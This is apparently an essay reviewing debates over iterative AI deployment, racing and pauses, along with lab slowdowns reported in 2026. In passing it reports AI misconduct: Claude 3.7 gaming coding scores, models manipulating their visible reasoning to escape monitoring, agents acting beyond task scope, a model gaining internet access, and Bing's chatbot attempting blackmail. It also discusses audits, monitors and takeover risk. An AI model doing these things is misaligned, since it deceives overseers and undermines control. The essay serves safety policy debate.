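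Habryka objected that none of this conflicts with there being a first critical try. NASA would do much worse without its experiments, but they still aren't sufficient. Another participant illustrated the point with Alice asking Bob whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob failing to answer her by explaining that sales bring in money. On this reading, Yudkowsky was asking whether people will learn enough from weaker systems, and his critics kept replying that people will learn something.

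Greenblatt accepted that as the question but thought the essay did little to answer it. He saw the disagreement as quantitative and found nothing in Yudkowsky's argument that could determine how much transfers for AI. Marks agreed. He thought each level of capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which work with weaker systems can reduce substantially. The reduction depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time and how closely the systems resemble the next ones. He included in this work preparation that doesn't directly align the stronger AI, such as making society harder to attack and getting weaker AI to do alignment research.

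This criticism of the essay seems fair. Yudkowsky argues, very plausibly, that the jump to superintelligence will change conditions far more than launching Mars Observer did, but the size of a change doesn't determine whether it breaks a particular method. One commenter put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a single future step differs crucially from all the earlier ones, since forecasters can usually learn from similar cases. That would be a reasonable default if nobody could say what the difference was. But the critics can name it in advance, which is that the AI will have a real option to take over for the first time.

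Shlegeris's doubts about the book, as Mowshowitz summarized them, concerned changes in the world before superintelligence arrives. A comment on *The Problem*, a 2025 MIRI essay, gives an example. If AI that roughly matches people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exists for several years before anything wildly superhuman, people will already be using it when superintelligence arrives. This makes the step to superintelligence less dangerous only if they can trust the AI helping them.

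### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a procedure for aligning an AI system by repeatedly detecting and fixing misalignment. Developers train a model and audit it in several largely independent ways, including trying to provoke bad behavior and inspecting its internal workings. If they find a sign of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They release the model only when the signs have stopped, and they keep monitoring it afterwards.

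The proposal depends on guesses that the loop will end after reasonably few rounds and that a model which gets through it is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic had already tried something similar on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model was gaming its scores on coding tasks, and partially fixed this by changing the training.

Each round also makes the audits a little less trustworthy, because a developer that keeps retraining until a model passes may be selecting for the ability to pass. Anthropic thought it plausible that a lab with excellent versions of all its proposed audits could repeat the loop thousands of times without doing much damage, but that an unlucky lab with only two or three audits could be in trouble after a handful of rounds. It also recommended that researchers deliberately build misaligned models to try to beat the audits.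 Success would show that the audits need work, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

The proposal is meant for early AGI at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expected its assumptions to start failing once systems became substantially superhuman at reasoning, and hoped that by then human-level AI researchers could do much of the safety work. Anthropic therefore accepts much of the fourth premise. Bumpers only have to work on AI researchers that people can still partly check, not on a superintelligence. Greenblatt also thought most of the problem was handing the work over to AIs that would do it well. That seems more achievable than getting today's methods to work all the way to superintelligence, but the handover could itself be a critical try.

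## The charge that iterative deployment rationalises racing

Soares told Altman that deploying weak systems looked like a rationalization for "the fun/cool work of pushing the capabilities envelope", which he thought was bad for everyone on balance. He was also questioning why OpenAI believed in the policy. He objected to any advance beyond the most capable existing AI systems, so his objection would apply equally to a lab with no competitors.

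In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) extended the charge to racing between labs. He wrote that people who worried about alignment in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race, and had hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, would go slowly. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that hope, and Alexander complained that OpenAI had never properly explained why it did this.

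Critics who make this charge claim four things, some of which could be true even if others are false. They say that OpenAI believes in iterative deployment because the belief is convenient, and that its releases attract money and rivals, which shortens the time left to solve alignment. They also say that gradual release does nothing to slow development, and that researchers could learn much of what they need from existing models.

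### A convenient belief

Alexander asked his readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while continuing to pump oil. An environmentalist might wonder whether there is any single, noticeable point at which the threat becomes real. The company's profits might also bias it toward waiting for a final proof that never comes. Alexander acknowledged that the two cases differ, because every half degree of warming does harm, whereas AI may do little harm until it reaches some dangerous level. He also found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company.

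Even if OpenAI believes in iterative deployment because it is convenient, the policy could still be right. People often have selfish reasons to believe true things, and critics still need to answer Altman's arguments about social adjustment and learning from use, whatever his motives were. Motive matters more where the evidence is unclear and the company itself interprets it, as with Altman's promise to change course.

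Alexander raised the same problem about OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Alexander asked who would estimate that chance and who would judge which projects are safety-conscious. He wanted firmer triggers, like the one ExxonMobil would set if it legally bound itself to change its ways when warming passed 1.5 degrees.

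Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He had seen the company's decisions up close, but some of them had also gone against him. Checking whether the labs slow down when, by their own arguments, they should is more useful than judging anyone's sincerity, and there were several chances to do this in 2026.

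### Lost time

Alexander described the harm of advancing the frontier as "burning timeline". In 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. But if progress on chatbots brings dangerous systems closer, even a harmless chatbot reduces the time left for alignment research.

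The forecasts show how much expectations changed, but not how much of that change OpenAI caused, or whether public release mattered more than the research behind it. Alexander's evidence about rivals is also ambiguous. He noted that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and that small startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. He concluded that OpenAI had moved everyone forward without gaining a lasting lead. But rivals that caught up within months were probably close behind already, and some would have got there anyway, perhaps later.

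In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes part of the claim while defending the company's strategy of leading by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He writes that this works better for a leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. Soares's judgment that advancing capabilities is bad on balance could still be correct if the acceleration does more harm than the good example prevents, and Amodei gives no estimate of either.

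### Gradual release at full speed

Alexander argued that if OpenAI really wanted society to adjust step by step, it would release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. Instead, it launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 a few months later. He thought nobody could believe that society had even partly adapted to any of them, and that OpenAI was gradual only in that it didn't do years of research in secret and release everything at once.

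The usual reply is that secrecy would be worse, because the public and governments would get a larger shock when a lab finally revealed a much stronger system. That is a good reason to release an existing model, but not to build the next one quickly. In any case, Soares told Altman that he would favor a lab doing its AGI research privately if it thought others would use the results unwisely. This secrecy might keep useful techniques from competitors, though it would also give the public less of the warning that Altman wanted it to have.

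### Learning from a frontier that stands still

Soares wrote in 2023 that if progress on capabilities stopped, alignment researchers would have many years of work to catch up on, much of it in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. He also thought that everyone would die if labs kept the existing balance between capabilities and alignment, or improved it only slightly. Alignment researchers Alexander consulted said they already had as much work as they could handle and would prefer to understand current models before the next generation arrived. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

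OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued the opposing view in *An Alien Mind* in September, writing that concrete progress on alignment had generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. His best example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. OpenAI avoids training the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. The technique depends on models that reason in this way. In mid-2023, OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could build them, so a halt a few months earlier would have left researchers without the technique.

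But Pachocki also reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on the technique. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Greater capability therefore gave OpenAI its main way of monitoring its models but is now making that method less reliable. A supporter of Soares could add that if more capable models were not built, there would be no need to monitor their reasoning.

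Pachocki's more serious challenge to Soares is his claim that researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how a model's training generalizes to new situations, and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, years of work on existing models might produce many useful findings but not the most important one. This is a guess, as is Soares's estimate of how much a pause would achieve. But the two men agree that this understanding is missing, which makes it odd to treat the years available for finding it as expendable.

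### Going fast now to gain time later

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning, but he reconstructed three arguments for speed from debates he had heard. In one, the most careful lab is two years ahead of its rivals, so it can slow down by two years without losing its place. Slowing down now would give its researchers two more years with language models that produce offensive text, whereas waiting until just before dangerous AI appears would give them two more years with systems close to the dangerous ones. On this argument, the lab should go at full speed now and slow down later.

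Saving a lead for later works only if the lead survives. For example, if a year of late research is as useful as three years of early research, saving the lead is better than using it early only if the lab has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping it. Alexander doubted that a lead would last, because DeepMind had thought it was establishing one and OpenAI had caught up.

Another argument is that a pause could make a later jump in AI capability sharper. If people do little AI research now, they leave easy improvements undiscovered, and the first AI somewhat smarter than humans could find them and quickly become far smarter. If researchers find these improvements early, further progress requires building enormous computers, which is slow and hard to hide. Altman's 2023 post raised a related worry about unused computing power, but this is a weaker objection to a halt that also restricts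 hardware.

Three and a half years later, a fast finish was still a prospect despite the early start. Pachocki expected the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those so far, with AI increasingly driving its own development. A later start might have led to an even faster finish, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Alexander called the last of the three the fire alarm argument. People laughed it off when Bing's chatbot tried to blackmail users, but a stronger AI might one day kill a few people and provoke a serious international response. It would be better for that to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, and going fast now might lengthen the interval for the same reasons as in the other two.

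He was skeptical of all three because they depend on so much going right later. Companies that are racing now would have to start behaving responsibly when the stakes rise, and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis. If anyone fails to do so, the time is lost and nobody benefits.

Alexander (2026) was more sympathetic to the idea of saving a lead in *Against SURA*, an essay against the view that each lab is obliged to stop on its own whatever its rivals do. He still preferred a global pause, ideally for decades. If that proved impossible, he wanted the leading labs that take alignment seriously to pause together at the last possible moment and spend their joint lead on safety research. He called this dangerous but couldn't think of a better plan in that case. The leads in his examples had shrunk from two years to six months or two months.

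### What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI first announced a slowdown on August 18. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed down because its AI agents had acted outside the scope of their task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because a forthcoming model, Astra, showed signs of reaching OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behavior.

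OpenAI reported that this caused great expense and delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The episode also fits the case for iterative deployment, which holds that developers will learn from weaker systems, since the company saw a failure and changed its practice. But OpenAI applied its monitoring to every training run that used tools only after the incident, and it later announced Astra as its newest model, as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* records.

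Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause in August, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both labs were slowing some releases or holding back some work, "but neither is stopping".

On September 6, Pachocki went further than his company's August announcement, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He thought the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly was defense, because people would need capable AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents, but he warned against letting this become an excuse for recklessness.

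Pachocki also said that OpenAI was still directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because he believed it was the only way to stay at the frontier. He did not think greatly accelerating the research was the right choice for the field collectively. This is much better evidence for the racing charge than speculation about what researchers enjoy. Each lab can think that everyone should slow down and still keep going because it expects the others to continue.

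OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. The same problem weakens any assurance the documents could give about the next model.

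Amodei (2026) had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the training delay was not a response to a specific security incident.

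These measures would probably gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) reported that the group's modeling put the effect of the six-week delay at a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue during it. Lifland thought this a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are highly uncertain.

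The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was blunter in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. After reading the new offer, he raised the slower speed in the analogy from 50 to 85.

Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They suggested defining the limits in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model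 predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had published OpenAI's own perplexity figures eight days earlier, although this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

The proposal would make OpenAI's 2023 promise far more precise, but only if someone filled in the details. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied or what would happen to one that didn't. It suggested only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki had already reported that this ability was declining, so it is hard to justify leaving the number for later. OpenAI also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised commercial competition for driving progress.

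The year's record counts against the simplest version of the charge, that companies use safety only as a pretext. Such a company would be unlikely to pause its largest training run or give rivals its internal figures. But the pauses were short, and the companies chose when each one began and ended. The pauses show that a lab will stop to repair a safeguard, but they don't show that it would stop because it doesn't know how to align what it is building.

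### Stopping alone or together

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied to Alexander that a single lab could halt its capabilities work, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if others failed to follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition. Irving also doubted that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, which companies seldom do.

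Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The promise to stop has the same weakness as Altman's from 2023, since the company itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

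In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky called for an enforced international halt, which would take the decision away from the companies. This answers the argument that rivals would continue, because no developer would lose its position under a halt that binds them all. The proposal does not depend on executives being dishonest, since a lab whose leaders sincerely want to slow down has as much to gain from binding its competitors as one whose leaders don't.

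Lifland, who does not speak for MIRI, also wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only in the United States can't be enough. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, and to try to slow China down as well. The outcome would then depend again on how long a lead lasts and whether the country ahead uses that time to work on safety.
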